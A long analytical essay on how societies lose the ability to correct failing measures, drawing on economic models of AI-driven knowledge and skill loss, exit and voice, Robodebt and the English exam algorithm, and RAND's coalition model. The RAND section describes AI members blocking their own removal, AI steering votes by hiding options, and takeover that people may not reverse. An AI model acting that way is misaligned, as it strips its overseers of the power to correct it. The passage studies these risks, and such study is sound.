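The usual explanation is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* calls this explanation "intuitively powerful". Suppose a parent would pay 30 shekels to avoid the embarrassment of being late. If a 10-shekel fine removes the embarrassment, being late costs her only 10 shekels. If the center then abolishes the fine and the embarrassment does not return, being late costs her nothing.

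On this account, lateness should have risen again once it was free, but it stayed at about the same level. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may not have known what would happen if they kept arriving late, and learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. They would still have known this after the fine was abolished.

Later critics have questioned how far the result applies to other penalties. Living Economics, an educational website, points out that the fine was a flat amount on the monthly bill and that few people knew who had paid it. A penalty that grew with each late pickup, or that parents had to pay in front of others, might have worked better. The experiment involved only ten centers and followed them for four weeks after the fine ended, so it can't show that the change was permanent. It does suggest that removing the stakes from a measure may not revive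 the sense of duty they replaced.

### How common knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI advice could trap a society in a state of low knowledge. They divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case. They assume that each kind makes the other more valuable, and that context-specific knowledge is worthless to people who have no general knowledge.

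A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds slightly to what medicine knows. She benefits from what she learns about the patient but hardly at all from her own addition to medical knowledge, so she ignores that addition when deciding how much effort to make. As a result, people learn less than would be best for society, even without AI.

AI then gives good advice about each case. Decisions improve at first, but people have less reason to work things out for themselves, so they add less to general knowledge. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear, so it shrinks unless people keep renewing it. As it shrinks, understanding a particular case becomes less useful, and people put even less effort into learning.

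Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. With an elasticity of 4, for example, a 10 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Let X be the stock of general knowledge and ε the elasticity. When X is small, the model implies that

effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to X²,
effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(ε/2).

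Suppose the stock of knowledge halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its earlier level, because there is less knowledge to go out of date. The stock then recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps shrinking if it is above 4. At an elasticity of 2, for example, people cut their effort only to a half, which is more than enough to maintain the stock. At 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little.

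Below that line, better AI advice reduces general knowledge, but a society with any knowledge left will build it back up to some positive level. Above the line, a society needs a minimum stock of knowledge to keep it from sliding toward zero, and more accurate AI raises that minimum. With an elasticity of 6, advice that cuts the reward for effort by 10 percent nearly doubles the minimum, as long as the stocks involved are small. If the advice is accurate enough, no starting stock can prevent collapse.

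Sharing knowledge more widely makes a society safer, because the same effort then adds more to what everyone can draw on. But this protection grows slowly, since each time a very large community doubles in size, the AI accuracy it can withstand rises by only a fixed amount.

The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge may not hold in practice. A patient can benefit from an AI system's correct prescription even if nobody understands why the drug works. The model describes a person who combines AI advice with her own understanding, so it applies less well to a system that does the whole job.

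### A moratorium followed by a cap

The same model implies that society does best with moderately accurate AI advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose a two-phase policy. A government would first suppress AI advice so that people had to rebuild general knowledge themselves. Once the stock of knowledge was safely above the minimum, the government would allow AI advice again but permanently limit its accuracy.

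MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, says a two-phase policy is generally necessary. The paper it summarizes makes a narrower claim, because a society that still has enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium. The moratorium also fails if the stock of knowledge has already fallen below the minimum needed without AI. A society in that position would be like the cloudy lake, and would have to restore some of its knowledge directly, perhaps by paying people to do research and publish it.

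The case for the moratorium also leaves out the harm it would do. The proof compares policies by their average welfare over an infinite future, so any temporary loss counts for nothing, even if the moratorium lasts a century. A real government would have to consider the patients who might die during that time because their doctors couldn't use a better diagnostic system.

The cap would also have to be quite precise. In very large communities, the best level of accuracy approaches ε/(1 + ε) of the level that causes complete collapse, or about 86 percent when the elasticity ε is 6. A regulator who overestimated the collapse level by 17 percent would set the cap at the true point of collapse.

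### Two models of lost ability

Two preprints from 2026 apply similar ideas to people's abilities, but their traps work in different ways. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring and testing ideas. With the numbers in his main example, this ability, z, changes according to

dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z,

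where s is the amount of exploration. Without AI, s is 0.85, and full use of AI that gives people ready answers lowers it to 0.25. The first term describes how exploration builds ability, and the second describes how ability fades.

The crucial assumption is the square in z², which makes ability hard to rebuild from a low level because people with little of it get much less from each hour of practice. Battu justifies this by arguing that learning depends on mentors, established routines and earlier knowledge. Without AI, ability in this example settles at about 0.95 as long as it starts above about 0.05. When AI use reaches half its maximum, ability settles at 0.71 and must start above 0.29 to get there. Once use exceeds about 58 percent of its maximum, ability declines toward zero from any starting level.

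A group whose ability has fallen to 0.04 will keep losing it even after giving up AI, because it forgets slightly faster than it learns. If the exponent were ½ instead of 2, the same group would learn more than 100 times as fast as it forgot. Battu acknowledges that an exponent below 1 produces smooth recovery. His numbers are also less alarming than the word "collapse" suggests, since a group that stopped using AI would recover unless it had lost about 95 percent of its maximum ability. But he chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

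Lost ability could also make it harder to abandon a bad measure. In Battu's model, each time ability halves, the chance of leaving an outdated routine falls by a larger factor. If the barrier to leaving has a strength of 1, halving ability from 0.8 to 0.4 divides that chance by about 3.5, and halving ability again divides it by another 12.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D:

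dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

People learn at rate α on the work they still do and forget at rate β on the work they delegate. Learning is slow when H is low, since people build on what they already know, but because of the 0.01 they can still start again from nothing. A second equation describes delegation, which rises when AI is more capable than people and when others are delegating.

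Park and colleagues' equation implies that capability rises back to 1 if people stop delegating (D = 0), which contradicts their claim that even complete removal of AI cannot restore lost capability. Recovery from 0 to 0.5 takes about twice as long as recovery from 0.5 to 0.9. Making the relearning term ten times smaller, at 0.001, lengthens that first stage by only about half.

They also claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo. Yet in their own simulations, recovery takes between 28 and 78 time units, depending on the size of the relearning term. Even the slowest recovery would take centuries only if each unit lasted about three years or more.

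The trap in this model comes mainly from the delegation equation. Once people have lost the skill and delegate everything, they have no reason to stop, and copying one another would keep them delegating even if the AI became useless. A complete ban would eventually restore their skill here, but in Battu's model a ban can come too late.

Partial measures also help. In Park and colleagues' simulations, capability settles at 0.305 instead of 0.159 when people take one AI-free day in every five. That is 92 percent higher, but still less than a third of full capability.

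The data Park and colleagues used can't establish that such a trap exists. They estimated the rate of forgetting from a single result in each of four fields, including the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. For pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a task as a 38 percent loss of skill. They also fitted the learning equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools over the same two decades. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the existence of a threshold.

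### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI could discourage people from adding to common knowledge, but doubt that collapse will follow. Their most important objection is that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It probably varies widely between fields. Doctors and lawyers need licenses, face lawsuits and care about their reputations, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers.

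An elasticity above 4 would also be unusually high for economic behavior. Most estimates of the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay are below 1. Learning could respond more strongly, because people can often stop learning without anyone noticing, but this needs evidence.

Another objection is that AI may produce general knowledge too. AlphaFold, for example, predicted the structures of many proteins, and biologists everywhere can use the results. Kallel and El Louadi use a simpler equation, in which the stock of knowledge settles at the level where new contributions match what goes out of date. Suppose a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year and people contribute 0.05 a year. The stock then settles at 0.5. If AI halves people's contribution, the stock falls to 0.25. But if AI also contributes 0.03 a year, the stock rises to 0.55 instead.

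Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In an extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge each period. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still shrinks as AI advice becomes more accurate. This result assumes that AI's own discoveries don't increase as its advice improves. If they do, or if AI helps people write up and share more of what they learn, total knowledge could grow.

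People may also use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and share what they find. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which AI made customer-support workers and professional writers more productive. These studies don't show what the workers did with the time they saved, or whether anyone else learned from what they did. If people consistently used the time AI saves to produce more public knowledge, the main mechanism of the collapse model would fail.

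Past fears about thinking tools have often been exaggerated. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, but writing also let them preserve and extend what they knew. Kallel and El Louadi see this history as a reason to be cautious about new alarms, but they admit that AI differs from writing because it can replace reasoning as well as store its results.

One of the proposed tests is whether AI advice gets worse as common knowledge declines. The test would be useful, but a negative result would not refute the original mathematical model, which holds the accuracy of AI fixed. In that model, common knowledge could collapse while each piece of AI advice remained as accurate as before.

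### From theorems to observations

If the models' assumptions hold, a trap exists, but Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical". Researchers have observed some of the steps toward such a trap, but nobody has observed the whole process in a society.

| Step toward a trap | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People learn less when AI provides answers | Short experiments, including the programming trials described earlier |
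| People share less knowledge in public | Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release |
| Less common knowledge makes people learn even less | No direct evidence at the scale of a society |
| Effort falls steeply enough to cause collapse | Nobody has measured the elasticity |
| Ability stays low after people stop using AI | No long-term test, and the small Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant lasting loss |

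Even the Stack Overflow result has more than one explanation. The fall was measured against similar sites and against regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, so AI was probably a major cause. But programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company websites, where researchers can't see it. Outsiders still lose knowledge that is kept inside a company, but the loss is smaller than if nobody had produced it.

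Battu proposes an experiment to test for hysteresis directly. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same final level of AI use by different routes. Some might use AI heavily for a long time and then cut back, while others use it lightly throughout. Some teams would then receive training to rebuild their skills, and every team would have to solve unfamiliar problems without help.

If the teams performed equally well, their past use of AI would not matter, and a society could recover just by using less of it. If the heavy users did worse, researchers would have to follow them long enough to see whether they caught up through ordinary practice. A gap that persisted until the teams received special training would be the best evidence yet that human expertise, like a cloudy lake, can fail to recover after the pressure is removed. Institutions would then need to preserve or rebuild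 expertise directly, because reducing their use of AI would not be enough.

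## Who has the power to force a reversal

Even when people know how to rebuild a lost ability or replace a bad measure, someone has to make the institution do it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to put pressure on an organization that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer closes a bank account or a parent keeps a child out of a state test. Voice means complaining, protesting or otherwise pushing for change from within.

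Neither leaving nor complaining does much unless the organization loses something it needs. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway did not improve even as it lost freight to trucks. The railway could draw on public money, so losing customers did it little harm, and the customers who left were the ones most likely to have complained loudly. The law schools that boycotted US News similarly lacked leverage.

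### When a government gives way

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, put up with the loss, or protest at some sacrifice to herself. If she protests, the government gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave. "Leaving" includes moving her money abroad, working less or voting for the opposition.

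Let L be the value to the government of keeping her loyalty, and E what she gets by leaving, where putting up with the loss is worth 0. If L is 4, the government ends up with 4 if it gives way, 1 if it ignores her and she leaves, and 5 if it ignores her and she stays. It therefore gives way only if it expects her to leave otherwise. If L is 0.5, it does better to ignore her whatever she does. A protest succeeds only when

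L > 1 and E > 0,

which means that the government needs her more than it needs what it took, and that she would really go.

The model also explains why silence is poor evidence that people are content. East Germans rarely protested while the Berlin Wall kept them in, and many observers thought the government did not depend on their support. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way out. They soon protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government gave in. People who can't leave may see no point in complaining when a bad measure hurts them, although optimists about proxy drift expect people to complain.

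Clark and colleagues assume that citizens have already organized, which is often the hardest part. Their basic game also leaves out courts, which mattered a great deal in Australia.

### Two algorithms and their victims

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers in England predicted their students' grades and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades so that each school's results would resemble its earlier results. A school's record became a proxy for what its current students could do, so a brilliant student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade.

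Students received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on August 13. About 39 percent of grades, some 280,000, were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on August 17 the government let them have the grades their teachers had predicted instead.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a different proxy. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the system divided each total by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, and unless she could prove otherwise, the government would demand money back.

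The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. The scheme began in 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using income averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

| | Exam algorithm | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 280,000 lowered grades | About 433,000 people |
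| When victims found out | All on the same morning | One at a time, over more than four years |
| Evidence of an error | A teacher's grade that differed from the algorithm's | Payslips, sometimes from several years earlier |
| Political position | Families across the whole country | Mostly poorer people, whom ministers often suspected of cheating |
| Alternative | Teachers' grades, already collected | Checking cases individually and giving up expected savings |
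| Time from public outcry to reversal | 4 days | Nearly 3 years |

The number of victims can't explain why England acted so much faster. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts and that the government pursued around 381,000 people for almost A$752 million. But the scheme added only about 2,000 victims a week on average, and each received a private letter. English students could compare results with their classmates within minutes, and many were about to lose a university place. Scotland had also set a precedent by abandoning a similar system two days before the English results came out.

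Australian welfare recipients had less political weight. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given the opposite impression for years. Recipients couldn't easily leave because they needed the payments to live, and speaking out became riskier. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* describes a campaign to deter victims from complaining by releasing their personal information to journalists.

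The official checks failed too. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that in 2015 one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for ministers, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The commission cleared four other people of corruption and said it lacked the admissible evidence to refer the two officials for prosecution.

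Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions went against income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's case. Robodebt ended after the government's chief legal adviser warned in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. That November, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

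In both cases the government replaced the proxy, but neither reversal undid all the harm. In England, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to 38 percent under the teachers' grades, and did not return to near its old level until 2023. The Australian government refunded the money, but some people had already died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. This brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was meant to recover, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

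Robodebt is evidence that people the state doesn't need can still force it to change. Its victims had little to withhold, but they eventually won because the government obeyed the law. The law took years to help them, and officials prolonged the delay by hiding what they knew.

### If the state no longer needs people

Pessimists expect AI to weaken people's leverage by making their loyalty less valuable. Kulveit and colleagues trace this effect through taxes, security forces and the law.

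Governments that depend on taxes from wages have a reason to keep their people educated, healthy and productive. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for tax revenue and willing soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. If most tax revenue came from companies that ran on AI, a government would lose less by neglecting its people.

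Even a dictator needs people to serve in the police and army, and they can refuse orders. On October 9, 1989, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces there did not fire on them. Automated forces might fire if ordered to, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. Human officials and judges also use discretion in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws too complex for people to follow, citizens might struggle even to work out which rule had harmed them.

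The closest historical comparison is "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized the industry and began keeping much more of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage depends on who receives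 the money, which would also matter for AI.

### Power that does not come from work

A state can evidently get rich from something other than its citizens' work and still answer to them. Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had universal suffrage by 1913, long before it had oil money to fight over. It now saves its oil revenue in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year.

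Even without oil, people can have leverage that doesn't come from work. British pensioners have mostly left the workforce, but because they vote in large numbers, governments since the early 2010s have promised to raise the state pension by at least 2.5 percent a year. Being needed for work also doesn't guarantee leverage. Foreigners make up over 90 percent of Qatar's workforce, but they can't vote in its elections, and an employer can usually replace any one of them.

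The game covers this because L includes votes as well as work. Suppose a citizen's total value is 4, with 2.5 from her work and taxes and 1.5 from her vote. If AI made her work worthless, L would fall to 1.5, which is still above 1, so the government would still give way. In a country without real elections, L could fall close to zero.

People can also have leverage through legal rights, as Robodebt's victims did, or through ownership. Someone with shares in an AI company can vote on its directors and receive part of its profits without working there. Share ownership would protect more people if it were widely spread, but many households own few or no shares.

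The pessimists' best answer is that rights, votes and property all depend on enforcement. A court ruling changes nothing unless officials carry it out, and a defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers and civil servants would stop obeying him if he stayed. If AI could replace those people, a government would risk less by ignoring the court or the election. Norway's example doesn't settle this, because its government still needs taxpayers, nurses and soldiers. No country has yet been able to do without these people, so nobody knows how long a country's laws would hold if it could.

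### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, offers a way to track this loss of influence using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

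In a police committee with five seats that decides by majority vote, any three members can win, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| AI seats | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, humans still hold the majority, but they can win without AI support only if all three agree. If the two AI systems vote together, they need to persuade just one human. The first AI seat makes the biggest difference, because it removes six of the ten possible three-vote majorities made up only of humans. A rule that humans must hold most of the seats would therefore protect much less than it seems to.

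Giving AI a vote like this is one of three ways Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose influence. Another is removing humans from decisions. If the committee shrank from five people to three, any two could decide, leaving only three minimal coalitions. Those coalitions would all be entirely human, but fewer people would have a say.

The third route is control of the agenda, in which AI decides which options people see. Suppose all five members are human and must choose between policies A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Between A and B, A wins by three votes to two. B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. An AI assistant that leaves out one option can therefore make any of the three win. The members would vote freely and might never notice, and a count of human seats would show no change.

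Moon and Boudreaux also describe a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Whether this is a disaster depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone outside it can change the rules. The number of coalitions isn't enough to tell, because five people who decide everything unanimously would also form a single minimal coalition.

The mathematics also does not prove that such a state would be permanent. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why people might not recover their influence. AI systems in control would have to choose to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. In the police committee, three AI members voting together could block any motion to remove them, but a city council could still abolish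 the committee. The loss would become permanent only if people had also lost control of the council and every higher authority that could overrule it.

### People who are still needed

AI researchers currently have leverage that pessimists expect most people to lose. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers need them, and many could easily find other jobs, so both L and E are high. A similar letter from people the companies didn't need would be much easier to ignore.

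But this leverage works better against one company than against the whole industry. A researcher who leaves for a rival hurts her old employer without slowing AI development. To slow the industry, employees at several companies would have to act together, and a joint letter at least shows them how many others share their concern. The letter's effect is hard to judge because the companies that paused some work that summer did so amid serious security incidents.

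In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI continues to take over this work, researchers may lose their leverage too.

The estimate is weak evidence of how soon that could happen. It covers one company, which used its own models to produce the ratings, and humans still supervised the work that Claude led. The other 74 percent may include the tasks hardest to automate, so the rise over six months may not continue at the same rate.

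The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much bargaining power people have left. If AI led 90 percent of the work on a new model but the company couldn't finish without the people doing the other 10 percent, those people could still stop the project. But there would be fewer of them, so they would be cheaper to win over. Paying 1,000 researchers an extra $1 million each to stay would cost $1 billion, while paying 100 would cost $100 million.

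Employees' leverage could therefore seem secure for a long time and then disappear quickly as AI took over the last essential tasks. Employees who want lasting limits on what their companies do would be safer getting those limits written into laws or enforceable contracts now than relying on a threat to quit later.

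## Signs that the ability to correct is failing

People who could lose leverage suddenly, as AI researchers might, need warning before it happens. A growing gap between a proxy and its goal is a sign of drift, but it doesn't show that correction is failing. In 2014, inspectors found serious drift in how crime was recorded, and their report was the first step toward repairing it. In the small model, correction is failing when people wait longer before acting (T rises) or remove less of the gap when they act (c falls).

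Signs of drift can disappear just as signs of failing correction appear. If a government ended its victim survey, for example, nobody could calculate the gap between recorded and actual crime any longer. That would hide any drift and make it harder to correct.

### Indicators for the four conditions

Some signs are measured much better than others. Governments have tracked survey response rates for decades, but hardly anyone has tested whether an organization could run without its AI.

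| Condition | What to measure | Reading | What would count as failure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Faults that professionals find without AI | Detection fell in Poland, with no significant lasting loss in Norway | People miss planted faults and don't improve with practice | Staff may guess which cases are tests |
| Recognition | Share of faults that outsiders find first | 57% of the computer breaches one firm investigated in 2024 | Insiders find almost none | The share also falls if outsiders lose access |
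| Independent measurement | Response to official surveys | 69% of US households in the jobs survey in 2025, down from 87% in 2015 | People who answer no longer resemble those who don't | A high response rate can hide a large bias |
| Independent measurement | Staff and independence of statistical agencies | 6 of 13 US agencies had permanent heads in July 2026 | Agencies drop important figures, or politicians alter them | Headcounts ignore experience |
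| Independent measurement | Survey answers written by AI | Under 1% at 12 firms, about 16% at another | Fakes change results and checks can't find them | Nobody counts the fakes that pass |
| Leverage | Time from documented harm to reversal | 4 days for England's exam grades, 12 years at Wells Fargo | The wait grows although the evidence is just as good | Averages leave out harms that nobody has reversed |
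| Leverage | Successful appeals | Patients appealed 12% of one type of US insurance denial in 2023 and won 82% of the time | People stop appealing, or win without changing the rule | Many wins may mean many bad decisions |
| Leverage | How often people overrule AI | No accepted measure | Reviewers approve planted errors | Managers can set a quota |
| Recoverability | Performance and recovery time in a drill without AI | No published series | Each drill takes longer, or the organization can't resume its work | Managers can prepare for an announced drill |

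The figure for outsiders comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, which reports how the victims of breaches it investigates first learned of them. In 2011, outsiders told 94 percent of the victims, and the median intruder had been inside for 416 days. By 2024 the median had fallen to 11 days. The drop is a fair example of institutions getting better at noticing their own failures. But in 14 percent of the 2024 cases, the victims learned of the breach from attackers who wanted a ransom, and a hospital gets no such notice when one of its measures stops tracking good care.

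### Who still answers surveys

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which contacts about 60,000 households a month. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) traces the fall in its response rate and reports a similar fall among employers, from 62 to 42 percent, in the separate survey that counts jobs. Household response reached a recent low of 64 percent in November 2025, just after a government shutdown, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*

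The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes both surveys, wanted the household survey to be precise enough to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate. It met that goal every month from fiscal year 2020 to 2025 but expected to miss it in future, so it raised the threshold to 0.3 points. Someone who tracked only whether BLS met its goals would see no decline, because BLS relaxed the goal to match the precision it expected.

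A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is wrong, and BLS warns that response rates are a poor guide to bias. Suppose 90 percent of people respond to a survey, and unemployment is 4 percent among them and 9 percent among those who don't respond. The true rate is 4.5 percent, so the survey is off by half a point. If only 70 percent respond, but unemployment is 4 percent among them and 5 percent among the rest, the true rate is 4.3 percent and the survey is off by only 0.3 points.

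GAO found that studies had detected only limited bias in the household survey, but those studies did not cover the years after 2021. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) cites evidence that unemployed people are more likely to drop out of the survey, which could make unemployment look too low. BLS's *CPS Response Rates* says the estimates remain reliable, but acknowledges that further declines in response rates would make real changes harder to detect.

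Each year BLS checks the employer survey against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of jobs. In February 2026 this check led BLS to publish a correction that lowered its job count for March 2025 by half a percent. A society can tolerate a weaker survey if it has another good source, so it matters how many sources would have to fail together before errors went uncorrected.

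BLS and the Census Bureau are also trying to fix the Current Population Survey. They plan to let households answer online from 2027, although officials told GAO that a lack of money might delay this. A field test is planned for July to October 2026, according to the Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026).

### Agencies with fewer people

Statistical agencies need experienced staff to notice when a survey has gone wrong. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen et al., 2026) found staff losses since 2024 at all 11 US agencies with available data. BLS lost about a fifth of its staff. The education statistics center lost the most, and its cuts threatened NAEP. Seven agencies had started hiring again, but a new graduate can't immediately replace someone who has run a survey for 20 years.

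Even a simple headcount can mislead. Employment records show that staffing at the Bureau of Economic Analysis fell 21 percent, but budget documents show a fall of only 10 percent. Pierson and colleagues think the budget documents report the number of people the bureau is allowed to employ rather than the number it has.

Independence is harder to measure. On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of BLS, after a weak jobs report and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the share of adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57 percent in June to 52 percent in September. This drop is an ambiguous warning, since people might distrust sound figures because a politician attacked them, or trust figures that someone has secretly altered.

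Former officials have organized their own check for tampering with US economic data. Erica Groshen, who once ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said in Straight Arrow's *Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged'* that a group of experienced insiders and data users knew what tampering would look like and had seen none. This is reassuring about 2026, but the check depends on people who learned the work inside an agency and still have contacts there.

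### Survey answers from machines

AI could damage surveys more directly by answering them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that gave itself an age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. In 6,000 trials of questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots, it passed 99.8 percent of the time. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

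A few fake responses can reverse a poll's result. If 51 percent of 1,000 respondents support a policy, adding 21 fake opponents turns that majority into a minority.

Westwood showed that such fraud is possible but acknowledged that nobody knows how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a commercial panel, where companies track people's devices and behavior over time. They also complain that he withheld his code.

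The table's figures come from a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study's detector caught all 125 surveys that the researchers had AI systems complete and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. The suspicious answers in the real surveys were poor, which suggests old-fashioned bots, since modern chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. But the survey company Prolific made the detector, paid for the study and has not let outsiders test it. Two of the researchers who wrote the reply to Westwood also have ties to Prolific.

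So far this mainly threatens online panels that people choose to join. Census interviewers visit or telephone households the government has selected. An online option would make it easier for a household to let AI answer, but a fraudster still couldn't enroll thousands of invented households.

### Reversals, appeals and overrides

The time from documented harm to reversal measures T almost directly, but an average can hide the worst cases. If an authority reverses five of ten documented harms after two years and never reverses the rest, the average time to reversal is two years, however long the other five continue. A useful record would also have to include the unreversed harms and how long each has been open. Even then, an institution could improve its record by refusing to investigate, because undocumented harms aren't counted.

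Appeals have a similar problem. KFF, a health policy research group, studied requests for treatment approval under Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health program for older people. Out of every 1,000 refusals in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 117, and insurers wholly or partly overturned about 96 of those. The high success rate shows that appeals can work, but it also suggests that many people who didn't appeal could have had their refusals overturned.

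RAND proposes tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Each measure is hard to interpret alone. If the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer overrules it 2 percent of the time. If the AI's error rate rises to 10 percent, a reviewer who still overrules it 2 percent of the time catches at most a fifth of its errors. Requiring reviewers to reject 5 percent of recommendations would probably produce many objections to trivial cases.

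Planting known errors among real cases, as in the error-detection test proposed earlier, solves part of this problem. Counting the votes humans hold, as in RAND's coalition measures, wouldn't show whether they use those votes to stop a mistake.

### Practicing without the system

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary staff and knowledge. The most convincing assessment is a drill in which people do the work without AI for long enough to encounter problems.

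Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule 400 patients a day. In the first drill without it, staff schedule 240 patients on the first day and 20 more each day after that, so they reach 400 on day nine with a backlog of 720. A few years later, they schedule 200 on the first day and improve by only 10 a day, so they reach 400 on day 21 with a backlog of 2,100. The first-day result fell by only a sixth, but the backlog nearly tripled, mostly because staff relearned the work more slowly.

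Accidents provide a rough substitute for drills. In May 2024 a ransomware attack cut the American hospital chain Ascension off from its electronic records. Staff went back to paper, and restoring access everywhere took about five weeks. That is how long the computers took to repair, but a drill would have to measure how quickly staff became competent without them.

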